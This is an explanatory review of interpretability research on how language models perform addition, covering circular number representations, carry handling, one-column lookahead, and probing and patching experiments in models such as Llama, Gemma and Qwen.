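When Zhou and colleagues removed long periods from the MLPs, the answers were off by 10, 50 or 100 but had the right last digit. When they removed short periods from attention, the answers were off by less than 6. They concluded from these errors that in this model the MLPs mostly estimate the size of the answer and attention mostly determines the remainder. In GPT-J, however, the MLPs build the whole helix for the sum.

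The circles came from pre-training on ordinary text. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same network on addition alone, it developed no such features and reached 94.4% accuracy, and its wrong answers were often off by one. A smaller GPT-2 trained from scratch reached only 54%, but it reached 100% when they gave it the number embeddings (the starting codes for number tokens) of a pre-trained model.

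Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, proposed a different set of circles, one for each digit. In Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, circular probes recovered all the digits of unseen numbers up to 2,000 about 91% and 92% of the time, while a probe for the whole value on one large circle succeeded less than 1% of the time. They then moved one digit of a number to the opposite side of its circle. In the prompt "375+0=", for example, flipping the tens digit should give 325. Llama produced exactly the intended number in 10 to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and came close in about half. A random replacement would succeed 0.1% of the time, so the circles have some effect, but not all the information passes through them at that point. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, a 2025 follow-up, also found a circular layout of digits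 in deeper layers, where linear probes again did poorly.

Digit circles and the helix differ in whether addition needs a carry. If the tens digit has its own circle, adding the angles for 3 and 5 in 36 + 59 gives 8, and the model still needs a carry from the units to reach 9. The helix includes a circle with period 100, on which adding the angles for 36 and 59 gives 95 directly.

Levy and Geva's experiments can't distinguish between these codes. On a period-100 circle, the numbers from 30 to 39 occupy an arc of 32.4°, and those from 40 to 49 occupy the next arc, so a probe can read the tens digit from a number's position without error. Moving a number to the opposite side of the circle adds 50 modulo 100, which changes 75 to 25, just as flipping the tens digit would.

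Periodic patterns alone are also weaker evidence than researchers once assumed. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text. They then trained several kinds of network on the same text. An LSTM, an older design that reads text through a single running memory, had a stronger period-10 signal than a transformer. Yet a linear probe recovered the last digit well from the transformer's embeddings and not at all from the LSTM's.

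A spectral peak shows only that the average vectors for numbers ending in 0, 1, 2 and so on differ from each other. If the vectors for numbers with the same last digit are widely scattered, the groups overlap and the peak is useless for classifying them. Fu and colleagues prove that the peak can be arbitrarily large while a linear classifier does hardly better than chance. This weakens arguments based on spectra, but not the patching results in GPT-J, which measure an effect on the answer.

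### How August plus six months becomes 14

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, that Llama 3.1 8B works out six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converting 14 into February, all in one forward pass. Months would be a natural case for rotation, and the model does hold them on a circle at the month's own token. With twelve months to a turn, August is at 240° and six months are 180°, so rotation would lead to 60°, which is February, without producing the number 14.

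The researchers first searched for small sets of directions at the last token that control the answer. Before the MLP of layer 18, they could swap the starting month or the number of months separately with over 95% success. After that MLP, control over the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, and they could swap the result instead. So the two inputs combine at that layer. But the circle of months does not reliably appear at the last token until layers 22 to 25.

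The researchers then patched activations between months and ordinary sums. When they copied the result from "6+8=" into any question about months, the model tended to answer February, about as often as it answers such questions correctly without patching. When they copied the result from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, the model answered 14. Patching in this direction worked in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were 100 too high, such as 114. They suggest that the model leaves the hundreds digit unspecified because it never needs one for months.

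It is unlikely that the activations held February in a form that the addition prompt happened to turn into a number, because one month and thirteen months after August are both September, yet the patched sums were 9 and 21. The patch also never made the name of a month more likely. Even for questions that the model got wrong, the patch gave the correct sum in 63% of cases, such as 30 for twenty months after October. The model often had the intermediate result but failed to convert it to a month. Feucht and colleagues do not know how that conversion works.

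The transfer from one task to the other is unusually good evidence for an unwritten intermediate result. The researchers searched for the controlling directions in each task separately, so the search did not favour directions that work in both.

The model also represents the 14 in circular form. Probes fitted only to ordinary sums found its angles for periods 2, 5 and 10 in the months task, and changing those angles moved the answer to the expected month. But the researchers had to make the circles ten times larger than normal for this to work. For that reason, Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a shorter account of the study, calls the story "compelling, but incomplete".

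Most of the addition in layer 18 comes from 28 neurons, 0.2% of those in the layer's MLP. Removing them reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons in the MLP reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups by period, and each group contributes to the circle with the same period. When the researchers removed two neurons that separate odd from even sums, the model put more weight on the numbers next to the right answer.

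### A result held for the next token

Gemma 4 12B, a Google model from 2026, writes one digit per token. To answer 52, it has to either keep the 2 available while it writes the 5 or compute the 2 afterwards. Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Readout* that the model already has the 2 when it writes the 5. They gave it additions and subtractions with answers up to 99, either as text or as an image. For each format, they found 22 directions that control the answer at the last token of the prompt, late in the network.

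Nine of these directions affect the digit that the model is about to write. The other thirteen have no direct effect on that digit but still encode the number. When the researchers combined the nine from a problem with the answer 52 and the thirteen from one with the answer 57, the model still wrote 5 first. The most likely next digit was then 7 in 77.6% of cases.

Addition and subtraction partly share a code. Directions found for one operation kept on average 77% of their effect when the researchers used them for the other in the same format. They kept 53% when transferred between text and images, but 91% if the researchers first rotated and rescaled the coordinates. Since repeating a number produces the same pattern, these directions seem to store any number the model is about to write, and they give little information about how it computed the sum.

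The Gemma results are also a reason not to generalize from Llama. Juan and colleagues selected the 11 controlling directions that best matched Fourier features in each model. These recovered 84% of the full effect on the answer in Llama 3.1 8B, but only 23% in Gemma. Setting the angles directly produced the intended number in 52% of attempts in Llama and about 5% in Gemma. Both models show periodic patterns, but in Gemma these patterns carry only a small part of the information that determines the answer.

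### Rotations and lookup tables

For short sums, the rotation view and the shortcut view mostly describe the same computation. Periods 2, 5 and 10 carry the same information as the ones-digit pathway in Haiku, and the period-100 circle and the growing term carry the estimate of size. Any feature that depends only on the last digit, such as "ends in 6", can be written as a constant plus a few waves whose periods divide into 10. In Llama, the heuristic neurons that respond to a range of results correspond to long periods, and those that respond to a remainder correspond to short ones.

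The views differ more about how the two numbers combine. A true rotation treats all pairs of digits alike, while a lookup table needs a separate entry for each pair. The neurons that Feucht and colleagues examined fall between the two. One of them responds when the starting value is a multiple of 5 and the number of steps leaves remainder 1 after division by 5, which is a lookup entry for a pair of remainders. Each neuron pushes the vector in its own fixed direction on the circle, and the pushes add up to the correct angle. Rotation therefore describes the result well, though no component performs one. For months, days and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons separate the two inputs in this way. For ordinary sums, all 28 respond to a mixture of both numbers, so the lookup description fits less well.

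Some features fit neither a circle nor a line. Haiku has features for numbers that begin with a 9, which cover 9, 90 to 99 and 900 to 999. These blocks do not repeat at a fixed interval. Even among two-digit numbers, a period-100 wave changes too gradually to switch on between 89 and 90. A network could produce such a sharp change by combining many more waves, but the helix's four periods are not enough. So neither storing the estimate as an angle nor using lookup features explains why Haiku answered 98 rather than 88 when researchers suppressed "ends in 6".

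## The view that models represent carries

The shortcut for 36+59 needs no carry, but it is harder to use for long sums that a model writes one digit at a time. For example, 3,444+4,555 is 7,999 but 3,445+4,555 is 8,000, so the first digit depends on a carry that starts in the units. Several groups have found signs that transformers represent such carries, first in small networks that only do arithmetic and later in general language models.

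### Small networks that only add

Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two five-digit numbers, with one digit per token and the highest digit first. It saw 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible sums, so it could not have memorized the answers. They split addition into three subtasks for each column:

- add the digits, keeping only the last digit of the column sum
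- make a carry, if the column sum is 10 or more
- pass a carry through, if the column sum is exactly 9, because such a column produces a carry only when it receives one

The network has three attention heads, and each of them looks at a different column. To work out the thousands digit, they divide the work like this:

| Column | What the head works out | Possible results |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands | last digit of the column sum | 10 |
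| Hundreds | a carry, a sum of exactly 9, or neither | 3 |
| Tens | a carry or no carry | 2 |

In 3,460+4,570, the thousands digits add to 7, the hundreds to 9 and the tens to 13. The tens produce a carry, which makes the hundreds carry too, so the thousands digit of the answer is 8. For the other middle digits of the answer, the attention heads shift by one column.

Quirke and Barez replaced each head's output with its average to see how much the head mattered. On sums that need no carries, the loss (the penalty for wrong predictions) rose from 0.05 to 3.7 when they replaced the output of the head that adds the digits, but only to 0.08 when they replaced that of either other head. They believe that the MLP then looks up the right digit for each of the 10×3×2 = 60 combinations. The MLP is large enough to store them all, but they did not test whether it works this way.

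The network gets about 99% of sums right, and its mistakes follow from how its heads divide the work. In 3,445+4,555, the units produce a carry that passes through the tens and the hundreds, because each of those pairs adds up to 9. The head that reads the tens detects no carry there, and no head reads the units at this point, so by these rules the network would answer 7,000 instead of 8,000. Quirke and Barez confirmed that it fails on such chains, for example 445+555.

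### Chains of nines

Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, fixed this weakness by adding a layer. More attention heads in a single layer had not helped, and neither had more training on chained carries. The smallest network that worked had two layers with three heads each.

Their explanation of how the deeper networks add starts by giving each column one of three states:

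- 1 if the column sum is 10 or more
- 0 if it is 8 or less
- U, for uncertain, if it is 9

The units column never receives a carry, so its state is 0 even when it adds up to 9. To find the carry out of a group of columns, the network takes the state of the highest column whose state is not U. In 555+448, the hundreds and tens columns are both in state U and the units column is in state 1, so the carry into the thousands is 1 and the answer starts with a 1. This method works from left to right, the order in which the network reads the digits.

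The one-layer network made 12,621 mistakes per million sums. Two-layer networks for numbers of 5 to 13 digits made between 0 and 3. The count was 199 for 14 digits and 10 for 15 digits. Quirke and colleagues also trained networks to subtract, or to both add and subtract. Of their 46 networks, 29 made fewer than ten mistakes per million.

They examined four networks closely with activation patching. When they swapped in activations that differed only in the carry that decides a digit, only that digit changed, while control swaps changed nothing. In a five-digit network, they kept only the 48 of 152 components needed under their account, counting each head or MLP separately at every token position. The network retained 94% of its accuracy, but none when they kept 48 randomly chosen components. This is strong evidence that a transformer can represent a carry and use it.

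The evidence for the uncertain state is weaker. It comes mainly from the outputs of some heads, which fall into three clusters, whereas the patching tests found only a yes or no for each column's own carry. Quirke and colleagues also have not shown how the network selects the column that decides a long carry chain.

In the two-layer networks that Kruthoff studied, where every position can attend to every other, attention picks out the columns that need a carry and the last MLP adds the carry. He reports the same arrangement in small networks that read from left to right, as language models do, but only suggestive evidence of it in three 7-billion-parameter language models. Quirke and colleagues studied networks with about 10 million parameters and make no claim about large models.

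### The carry as part of a decimal number

The most detailed study of carries in a general language model is by Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*. They gave Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers and writes one digit per token, 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. They recorded its activations at each answer digit, mainly after the last layer, and stopped every answer at its first wrong digit so that the mistake could not affect later digits. The task is hard for this model, which got 86% of digits right on a test set but only 28% of whole answers.

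Wen and colleagues propose that the model doesn't compute the carry as a whole number. Instead, it estimates a quantity they call the carry potential, which adds up everything to the right of a column:

Φ_k = s_(k−1)/10 + s_(k−2)/100 + … + s_0/10^k

where s_0, s_1 and so on are the column sums. The carry into column k is the whole part of Φ_k.

In 123+392+136, the units add up to 11, the tens to 14 and the hundreds to 5. For the hundreds column, the potential is 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, so the carry is 1 and the hundreds digit is 5+1 = 6. The full answer is 651. Adding the numbers without their hundreds digits gives the same potential, since 23+92+36 = 151, which is 1.51 hundreds.

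The potential also explains why chains of nines are difficult. In 3,445+4,555, the potential at the thousands column is 0.9+0.09+0.01 = 1, which gives a carry of 1. In 3,444+4,555, it is 0.999, so there is no carry. A model that estimates the potential has to be accurate to a thousandth to tell these sums apart.

### Mistakes near whole numbers

Wen and colleagues assume that the model's estimate of the potential is slightly off and that the model then rounds it down:

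carry used = ⌊Φ + ε⌋

The error ε follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The carry comes out wrong when ε pushes the estimate across a whole number. If δ is the part of Φ after the decimal point, the probability of this is

P(error) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1−δ)/σ)

where Q(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds z. The first term covers estimates that fall below the whole number under Φ, so that the carry is one too small. The second covers estimates that reach the next whole number up, which makes the carry one too large.

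The formula predicts that mistakes cluster around whole numbers. With σ = 0.05, it gives these error rates:

| Carry potential Φ | Predicted error rate |
|---|---|
| 1.51 | practically 0 |
| 1.90 | 2% |
| 1.96 | 21% |
| 2.00 | 50% |

Qwen3-4B's mistakes show this pattern. They are common when the potential is close to 1 or 2 and rare when it is close to 1.5. The best-fitting curve has a σ of about 0.05 and accounts for 80% of the variation in the error rate (R² = 0.80). The fit includes only off-by-one errors, which make up most of the total. At the fifth answer digit, 657 of 705 wrong digits were one too high or too low.

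The same pattern appeared in Qwen3-8B, with 12-digit numbers and σ at about 0.05, and in Google's Gemma-3-4B-IT, with σ at about 0.07. When Qwen3-4B added more than three numbers, σ rose to 0.12 for four numbers and 0.25 for five. The first and last digits of the answer do not follow the pattern well.

Other imprecise methods would also make errors cluster near whole numbers, so the clustering does not prove that the model holds a noisy decimal number. For example, a model might read the next column to the right exactly and assume an average value for the columns below that. With three numbers, those lower columns contribute between 0 and 0.3 to the potential, with a standard deviation of 0.05, the same as the fitted σ. Such a model would make its mistakes within 0.1 of a whole number, even without random noise. This method cannot fully explain the results, since it would predict a σ of only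 about 0.06 for four or five numbers, but it shows that the fit for three numbers does not establish which mechanism the model uses.

### The layout of the activations

Wen and colleagues plotted the model's last-layer activations with UMAP, a method that flattens high-dimensional data onto a map and is designed to keep nearby points together. The activations form ten clusters, one for each answer digit, and each cluster divides into three parts for carries of 0, 1 and 2. Activations for the same column sum form a path through neighbouring clusters. If the column sum is 1, for example, the path runs from answer digit 1 (no carry) to 2 (a carry of 1) to 3 (a carry of 2). Carry potential rises along the path, and most wrong answers lie in the gaps between clusters.

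Flattened maps can create patterns that are not in the data, so Wen and colleagues also measured distances between the original vectors and found the same order along the paths. A linear projection showed only the ten digit clusters.

The paths break between 9 and 0, whose clusters lie far apart. Other researchers have found circles in which 9 and 0 are neighbours. Wen and colleagues argue that the distance between the clusters makes the model unlikely to confuse these two digits. That is hard to reconcile with their own formula, in which carry errors don't depend on the column sum. Under that formula, a missed carry should turn a 0 into a 9 as easily as a 4 into a 3. If mistakes between 9 and 0 are rarer, some of the other mistakes probably arise after the model has handled the carry, when it chooses between two similar output tokens.

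### Reading the carry from the activations

Wen and colleagues trained simple linear probes on the last-layer activations at the fifth answer digit:

| Quantity | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| Digit the model writes | 98.8% |
| Last digit of the column sum | 98.6% |
| Carry into the column | 96.8% |
| Correct answer digit | 94.9% |
| Carry potential, rounded down | 92.1% |
| Whether the model's digit is right | 82.4% |

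The column sum is almost always readable, which fits the idea that the model adds the digits of a column correctly and goes wrong on the carry. A stronger probe also supports this idea, recovering the full column sum (0 to 27) in 89% of cases on a set where half of the model's digits were wrong. In the remaining cases, the model may have failed to add the column itself.

The 96.8% for the carry does not show that the model still stores the carry separately in the last layer, because that layer also contains the digit the model is about to write. A probe could get the carry from that digit and the column sum. For example, if the column sum ends in 5 and the digit is 6, the carry must be 1.

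Earlier layers give better evidence that models represent carries. Probes recover little information about the current digit before layer 24, where the column sum and the carry potential become readable almost at once. When Wen and colleagues applied the model's final output step directly to each layer's activations, it did not produce the right digit until about layer 30. So for several layers the model seems to hold the result in a form that it cannot yet turn into a token. Information about the carry increased most sharply in the outputs of attention, which brings in digits from other columns, and the increase in the MLP outputs mostly came afterward.

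The probes also don't settle whether the carry is graded. The probe for the whole-number carry did better than the one for the potential, but that may be because estimating a precise value is harder. The ordering along the paths is more direct evidence for a graded carry.

### Changing the carry

If the position along a path represents the carry, moving an activation along the path should change the answer. Wen and colleagues tested this on column sums ending in 3, where a carry of 1 gives the digit 4 and a carry of 2 gives 5. They took the direction from the centre of the "4" cluster to the centre of the "5" cluster and pushed activations along it until the model's answer changed. They report four examples:

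| Carry potential | Correct digit | Model's digit | Push needed to change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.62 | 4 | 4 | +0.5 |
| 1.96 | 4 | 5 | −0.1 |
| 2.00 | 5 | 4 | +0.3 |
| 2.36 | 5 | 5 | −0.5 |

Small pushes corrected the two wrong answers, while the two right ones needed larger pushes to change. Wen and colleagues take this as evidence that a carry-like direction controls the answer. However, they made these changes in the last layer, just before the model converts the vector into a token. Any push there from typical "4" activations towards typical "5" activations should favour the token "5", whether or not the direction is related to carries. An answer that scores only slightly above the alternative would also take a smaller push to change. It would be much stronger evidence if a similar push at layer 24 produced the right change in the answer.

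Their last experiment tries to correct the model's mistakes. One probe reads the last digit of the column sum and another estimates the carry potential. If the model's digit doesn't match the column sum plus a plausible carry, the method replaces it. With a tolerance of 0.1, an estimate of 1.95 makes carries of both 1 and 2 plausible, so the method keeps a digit that matches either one. In Qwen3-4B, this raised the share of correct digits from 86.3% to 89.6%, correcting 30% of the wrong digits and spoiling about 2% of the right ones. A single probe for the correct digit did almost as well in that model, with 89.1%, and did better than the two probes in Qwen3-8B.

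Wen and colleagues then replaced each probe in turn with the true value, using no tolerance:

| Column sum | Carry | Correct digits |
|---|---|---|
| from the probe | from the probe | 86.7% |
| true value | from the probe | 90.5% |
| from the probe | true value | 96.0% |

They conclude that the noisy carry is the main bottleneck in the model's arithmetic. That is probably right in direction, but the numbers measure the probes more than the model. Without a tolerance, the method always writes the column sum plus the carry, so the 96.0% is the accuracy of the column-sum probe and the 90.5% is the accuracy of the estimated carry. Multiplying the two gives 86.9%, almost exactly the result with both probes. So the carry is harder to read from the activations than the column sum. Part of the difference may come from estimating a potential and rounding it down, which was also the less accurate way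 to read the carry at the fifth digit.

### Whether language models have a carry mechanism

The idea that language models have no carry mechanism comes partly from short sums such as 36+59, for which the attribution graph in Claude 3.5 Haiku contains no carry. It also comes from failed attempts to change a carry. Baeumel and colleagues swapped digits in Llama 3 8B, which worked about half the time on sums without carries. They also tried swaps that should produce a carry. For 347+231 = 578, they replaced the activity of the tens neurons with that from 347+482 = 829. The answer should become 528 if those neurons determine only the tens digit, or 628 if they also pass on the carry from 4+8. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) reports that these swaps failed to adjust carries properly.

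*Addition in Four Movements* reports that probes can read column sums and signs of a carry from the middle layers of Llama 3 8B Instruct, which belongs to the same family of models. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't show that the model uses them.

The results from Qwen3-4B count against the strong claim that language models do not represent carries at all. The model writes long sums from the left and gets most digits right, so it must be using some information about the columns it has not yet written. Its mistakes are also mostly the kind that a misjudged carry would produce. But the study gives no evidence that the model passes a carry from column to column, as people do on paper, so the weaker claim that language models do not use this school procedure remains possible.

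A graded carry resembles the shortcut in Haiku because both combine an exact digit with an estimate of size. Haiku estimates the whole sum, while Qwen3-4B seems to estimate the part of the sum to the right of the current column. To compute the hundreds digit of 123+392+136, it needs only an estimate that places 23+92+36 between 100 and 200, not the exact value of 151. A magnitude pathway like the one in Haiku could provide this estimate, and a researcher who looked only for a feature meaning "carry the 1" could miss it.

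Results from small addition networks suggest that a graded carry may be a sign of incomplete learning. Wen and colleagues examined two of the networks from Quirke and colleagues. In the partly trained network, they found continuous paths between the digit clusters and mistakes near whole numbers, as in Qwen3-4B. The clusters were more separate in the fully trained network. Similarly, when Quirke and colleagues gradually changed the carry signal in their accurate networks, the output switched abruptly. General language models get much less practice at long addition, so their carry may stay graded.

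No one has yet shown that researchers can switch a carry on and off in a large model with the right effect on the answer. Dalton tried this in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model, using pairs of sums in which a different carry should change just one digit. Probes could read the carry, but pushing activations along the probes' directions did not control it. Direct patching never produced the right complete answer. A method that learns which part of an activation to swap did so in 12.5% of 64 pairs, and in 1.6% for an earlier version of the model.

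These failures are only weak evidence that models don't represent a carry when they add without written steps, because Dalton's patches replaced part of the model's written working. The model may have been able to read the carry elsewhere in the text. Dalton also points out that the carry could be spread over many components or stored in a form that these methods cannot change.

A successful swap would also need checking, because methods that search for the part of an activation to swap can create a link that the model itself does not use. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show this in *Parasite Features* for two-digit addition, among other tasks. For a carry, the search could combine two unrelated directions, one that differs between sums with and without a carry and one that adds a constant to the answer. Swapping the combination would then change the answer as expected, even if the model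 never used the first direction to add.

Wen and colleagues concede that their evidence, which comes from maps and probes, does not locate the circuit that computes the carry. They chose models that write one digit per token so that each activation belongs to a single column. They expect that in a model that writes three digits per token, the carries between those digits would be mixed with the rest of the number and harder to isolate.

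## How many columns ahead a model works out the carry

In 147+855 = 1002, the first digit of the answer depends on the last digits of the inputs. The units add up to 12 and carry 1. The tens and the hundreds each add up to 9, so each carries only because it receives a carry. With 852 in place of 855, the answer would be 999. A model that writes the highest digit first must therefore choose between 1 and 9 before it has written anything.

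A model could work out the whole chain of carries in advance. The two-layer addition networks of Quirke and colleagues do this with almost no mistakes, so the transformer design allows it. A general language model might instead use only the next column or two and guess when those columns don't determine the carry.

### How often one column is not enough

Suppose a model adds m numbers and looks only at the next column to the right. It can work out that column's sum s, but not the carry into it from further right. That carry can be anything from 0 to m−1. It cannot reach m, because even a column of nines that receives a carry of m−1 totals only 9m + (m−1) = 10m−1.

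The unknown carry matters only if it could lift the total to the next multiple of ten. This requires the last digit of s to be at least 11−m, which is true for m−1 of the ten possible digits. When the digits are random, all ten last digits are equally likely, so looking ahead one column leaves the carry undecided in (m−1)/10 of cases. For two numbers, this happens only when the column sums to 9. In 147+855, for example, the tens digits sum to 9, so they alone don't determine the carry into the hundreds.

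| Numbers added | Undecided if the column sum ends in | Share of cases | Right with a coin toss | Right with the best guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 10% | 95% | 95.5% |
| 3 | 8 or 9 | 20% | 90% | 96.6% |
| 4 | 7, 8 or 9 | 30% | 85% | 95.1% |

The last two columns show how often such a model would get the hundreds digit right when it adds three-digit numbers. Guessing well helps a lot when adding three or four numbers because the possible carries are not equally likely. For example, if four tens digits add up to 17, the units change the carry only if they add up to at least 30, which happens 2% of the time.

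### A one-column rule

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) propose in *The Lookahead Limitation* that language models look exactly one column ahead and choose at random when that column leaves the carry undecided. They tested open models from 2023 and 2024, including Mistral-7B and two sizes of Gemma 2, which write one digit per token, and Llama 3, which writes up to three. Each test set had 5,000 sums of three-digit addends, with one set for each number of addends from 2 to 11.

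The predicted accuracy for the first digit of the answer is 97.4% with two numbers, 92.8% with three and 87.8% with four. These figures are higher than the coin-toss figures in the table because they are calculated as if all possible column sums were equally likely, although two random digits add up to 9 far more often than to 0 or 18.

When adding two numbers, Gemma-2-2B got 92.2% of first digits right, Mistral 94.0% and Gemma-2-9B 98.8%. With more numbers, accuracy fell roughly along the predicted curve, and dropped below it for eight or more. Gemma-2-9B exceeded the predicted accuracy with two numbers, although Baeumel and colleagues describe their rule as an upper limit on what the models can do. A model that looked one column ahead and guessed well would still be right about 95% of the time with four numbers, so a short lookahead cannot explain the whole decline. The models must also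 guess badly or make other mistakes.

A more direct test used five sets of 100 sums, each with a different pattern of carries. The hundreds digit was right this often:

| Example | Tens column | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 231+124 | no carry in or out | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| 236+125 | carry in, none out | 96% | 100% | 99% |
| 252+163 | carries by itself | 99% | 100% | 100% |
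| 246+155 | sums to 9, carry passes through | 68% | 77% | 94% |
| 256+142 | sums to 9, no carry | 75% | 71% | 80% |

The models make mistakes on the sums where the rule predicts them, but fewer than it predicts. A model that used only the tens column to work out the carry could not distinguish 246+155 from 256+142. However it guessed, any gain on one kind of sum would be offset by a loss on the other, so its accuracy percentages for the two kinds would add up to about 100. They add up to 143, 148 and 174, so all three models must use some information from the units. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that Gemma-2-9B does well on the first kind because it tends to add the carry when uncertain, but that habit would have given it a very low score on the second kind, where it still got 80%.

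Their probing results leave the same possibility open. When Mistral and Gemma 2 were about to write the hundreds digit, linear probes recovered the tens digit of the answer noticeably better than the units digit, for which accuracy stayed below 24% in every layer. Baeumel and colleagues conclude that the models disregard the units. However, a model needs only the carry from the units, not the digit. Someone who knew only whether the units carry could guess 0 if they do and 9 if they don't, and would be right 19% of the time. We might therefore expect a probe to score below 24% even if the model knows the carry.

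Llama 3 8B got every sum of the last two kinds right. It writes a three-digit answer as one token, so it can evidently work out the carry from the units within a single pass. It does worse when a carry has to cross from one token to the next. Accuracy on the thousands digit dropped sharply in sums like 111,382+111,634, where the tens carry into the hundreds, which sum to 9 and so pass the carry on to the thousands. The 70-billion-parameter version got this digit right in 48% of such sums, compared with 67% when the hundreds carried by themselves and 79% when nothing carried. Since it got 21% wrong even without carries, some of its mistakes must have another cause.

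### Separate neurons for separate digits

In *Modular Arithmetic*, the study that swapped single digits between sums in Llama 3 8B, Baeumel and colleagues identified neurons for each digit position. They scored every neuron by how similar its activity was across sums with the same pair of digits in one column, such as 7+1 in the units, and how much it differed between sums with different pairs there. On average, about 60% of the neurons in a layer scored high enough to be placed in the units, tens or hundreds group, and the groups were largely distinct.

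The separation is imperfect. Swapping the hundreds group raised the probability of the intended answer by 46 percentage points, and no other mixture of the two answers gained more than about 5 points. Swapping the units group raised the probability of the intended answer by only 31 points, and answers that also took the tens digit from the other sum gained 11 points.

Swapping the tens group did not transfer the carry along with the tens digit. Swapping the group from 347+482 into 347+231 raised the probability of 528 much more than that of 628, the answer with the carry. Llama 3 8B normally handles such carries well, so the carry information must take another route.

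In Gemma-2-9B the tens neurons do affect the hundreds digit. Just before writing the first digit, the model has a large hundreds group that lasts to the final layer, a tens group that is large only in layers 28 to 31, and no units group. Baeumel and colleagues repeated the tens swap there on 200 pairs of sums. For a sum like 347+231, the probability of starting with 5 fell by 49.6 points and that of starting with 6 rose by 48.8. The swap added one to the original digit, as a carry should, rather than copying the 8 from the other sum, 829. This comes closer to switching on a carry in a general language model than the attempts in Llama and Olmo did, but the experiment measured only the first digit and did not try to switch a carry off.

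The two models probably differ because of what each output token contains. Llama's tens neurons must produce the tens digit for the same token as the hundreds digit. When Gemma produces the hundreds digit, the tens column matters only if it affects the hundreds.

The search used only sums without carries, so it would have missed any neuron that responds only when the units carry. The missing units group is therefore weak evidence for a one-column rule.

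### A fixed rule or a graded estimate

Wen and colleagues propose that a model estimates the carry potential, which combines all the columns to the right, and makes mistakes when this is close to a whole number. The swap in Gemma fits that account too, since 47+82 is 129 and 47+31 is only 78. Both accounts also predict mistakes when the next column sums to 9, so ordinary tests hardly separate them. Some sums would. This table gives the predicted error rates for the highest digit, using the noise level that Wen and colleagues fitted to Qwen3-4B (σ = 0.05):

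| Sum | Columns to the right add up to | One-column rule | Graded estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140+251 = 391 | 9, then 1 | 50% | 4% |
| 149+249 = 398 | 8, then 18 | 0% | 34% |
| 150+250 = 400 | 10, then 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 1,444+2,555 = 3,999 | 9, 9 and 9 | 50% | 49% |

Runs of 9s of different lengths help show how a model works out the carry. Under the one-column rule, a single 9 is as hard as a run of four. A graded estimate would be wrong about a quarter of the time after a single 9 and nearly half the time after a longer run. A model that worked out the whole chain of carries would be right for a run of any length.

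The cascades that Baeumel and colleagues tested pass through only one column that sums to 9, but the results still favour a graded estimate. With random digits and the same σ, a graded estimate should get the hundreds digit right in about 68% of sums like 246+155 and 76% of sums like 256+142. Gemma-2-2B got 68% and 75% right. The match may be partly luck, because σ comes from another model that was adding three numbers, and Mistral did better on the first kind of sum than on the second. Qwen3-4B's mistakes are also evidence against a coin toss. A coin toss would spread them over potentials from 0.8 to 1.2, but the fitted error curve is already close to zero at 0.85 and 1.15.

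In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked models including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 27B to add pairs of numbers with up to 100 digits and write only the answer. Most of Opus 4.1's mistakes were "close carry errors", where the first wrong digit is one too high next to a column that totals 9, or one too low next to a column that totals 10. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro more often misaligned the two numbers. Some of these models can reason in writing before they answer, so their mistakes may not all come from a single pass.

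Errors on close carries fit both the one-column rule and a graded estimate because the totals include the incoming carry. A total of 9 can be a column sum of 9 or a sum of 8 plus a carry, and a total of 10 can be a sum of 10 or a sum of 9 plus a carry. In random numbers, only about half of the close carries come from columns that sum to 9. The one-column rule would produce errors only in that half, while a graded estimate would produce some in the other half too. Bie and colleagues do not report how many errors fall in each group.

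They find that close carry errors are largely independent of each other. If a model gets each close carry wrong with probability p, its chance of solving a sum with n close carries should be (1−p)^n. They checked this on sums with exactly 15 close carries by counting how many of those carries a model got right before its first mistake. Gemma 3 27B followed the formula closely, while several other models were more reliable on the last close carry.

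Long runs of columns that sum to 9 should break this independence. If a model starts its answer to 3,445+4,555 with 8, that digit already implies a carry out of every lower column, and the zeros follow from it. Such runs are rare in random numbers, but the 10,000 sums in the study should contain about 450 runs of three or more columns, enough for a first look at how errors change with run length. Bie and colleagues do not sort their results by run length.

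*The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) does describe a test set sorted by the longest run of such columns, with 500 sums of 32-digit numbers for each minimum length. But it is for masked diffusion models, which fill in blanked-out tokens and do not have to write from left to right. The effect of long runs on general language models that write from left to right remains an open question. For shorter runs, the results favour an imprecise estimate from more than one column over a strict one-column rule.

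### Writing the lowest digit first

If a model writes the answer to 147+855 from the right, it writes 2, 0, 0 and then 1. It no longer has to look ahead, because each digit it has written reveals whether that column produced a carry. The two digits being added are enough to show this unless they sum to 9. *The Confidence Shortcut* explains that the answer digit in that column then shows which case applies, since 0 means a carry came in and went out again, and 9 means there was no carry.

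The same works for up to ten numbers. With s_k for the column sum and c_k for the written digit, the carry that came in was

r_(k−1) = (c_k − s_k) mod 10

and the carry that goes out is

r_k = (s_k + r_(k−1) − c_k) / 10

So one column is always enough, however long the chain of carries. But the model relies on its own output, so one error can cause another. If it omits the carry into the tens column of 147+855 and writes 9, that 9 will make it omit the carry into the hundreds too, and the answer becomes 992.

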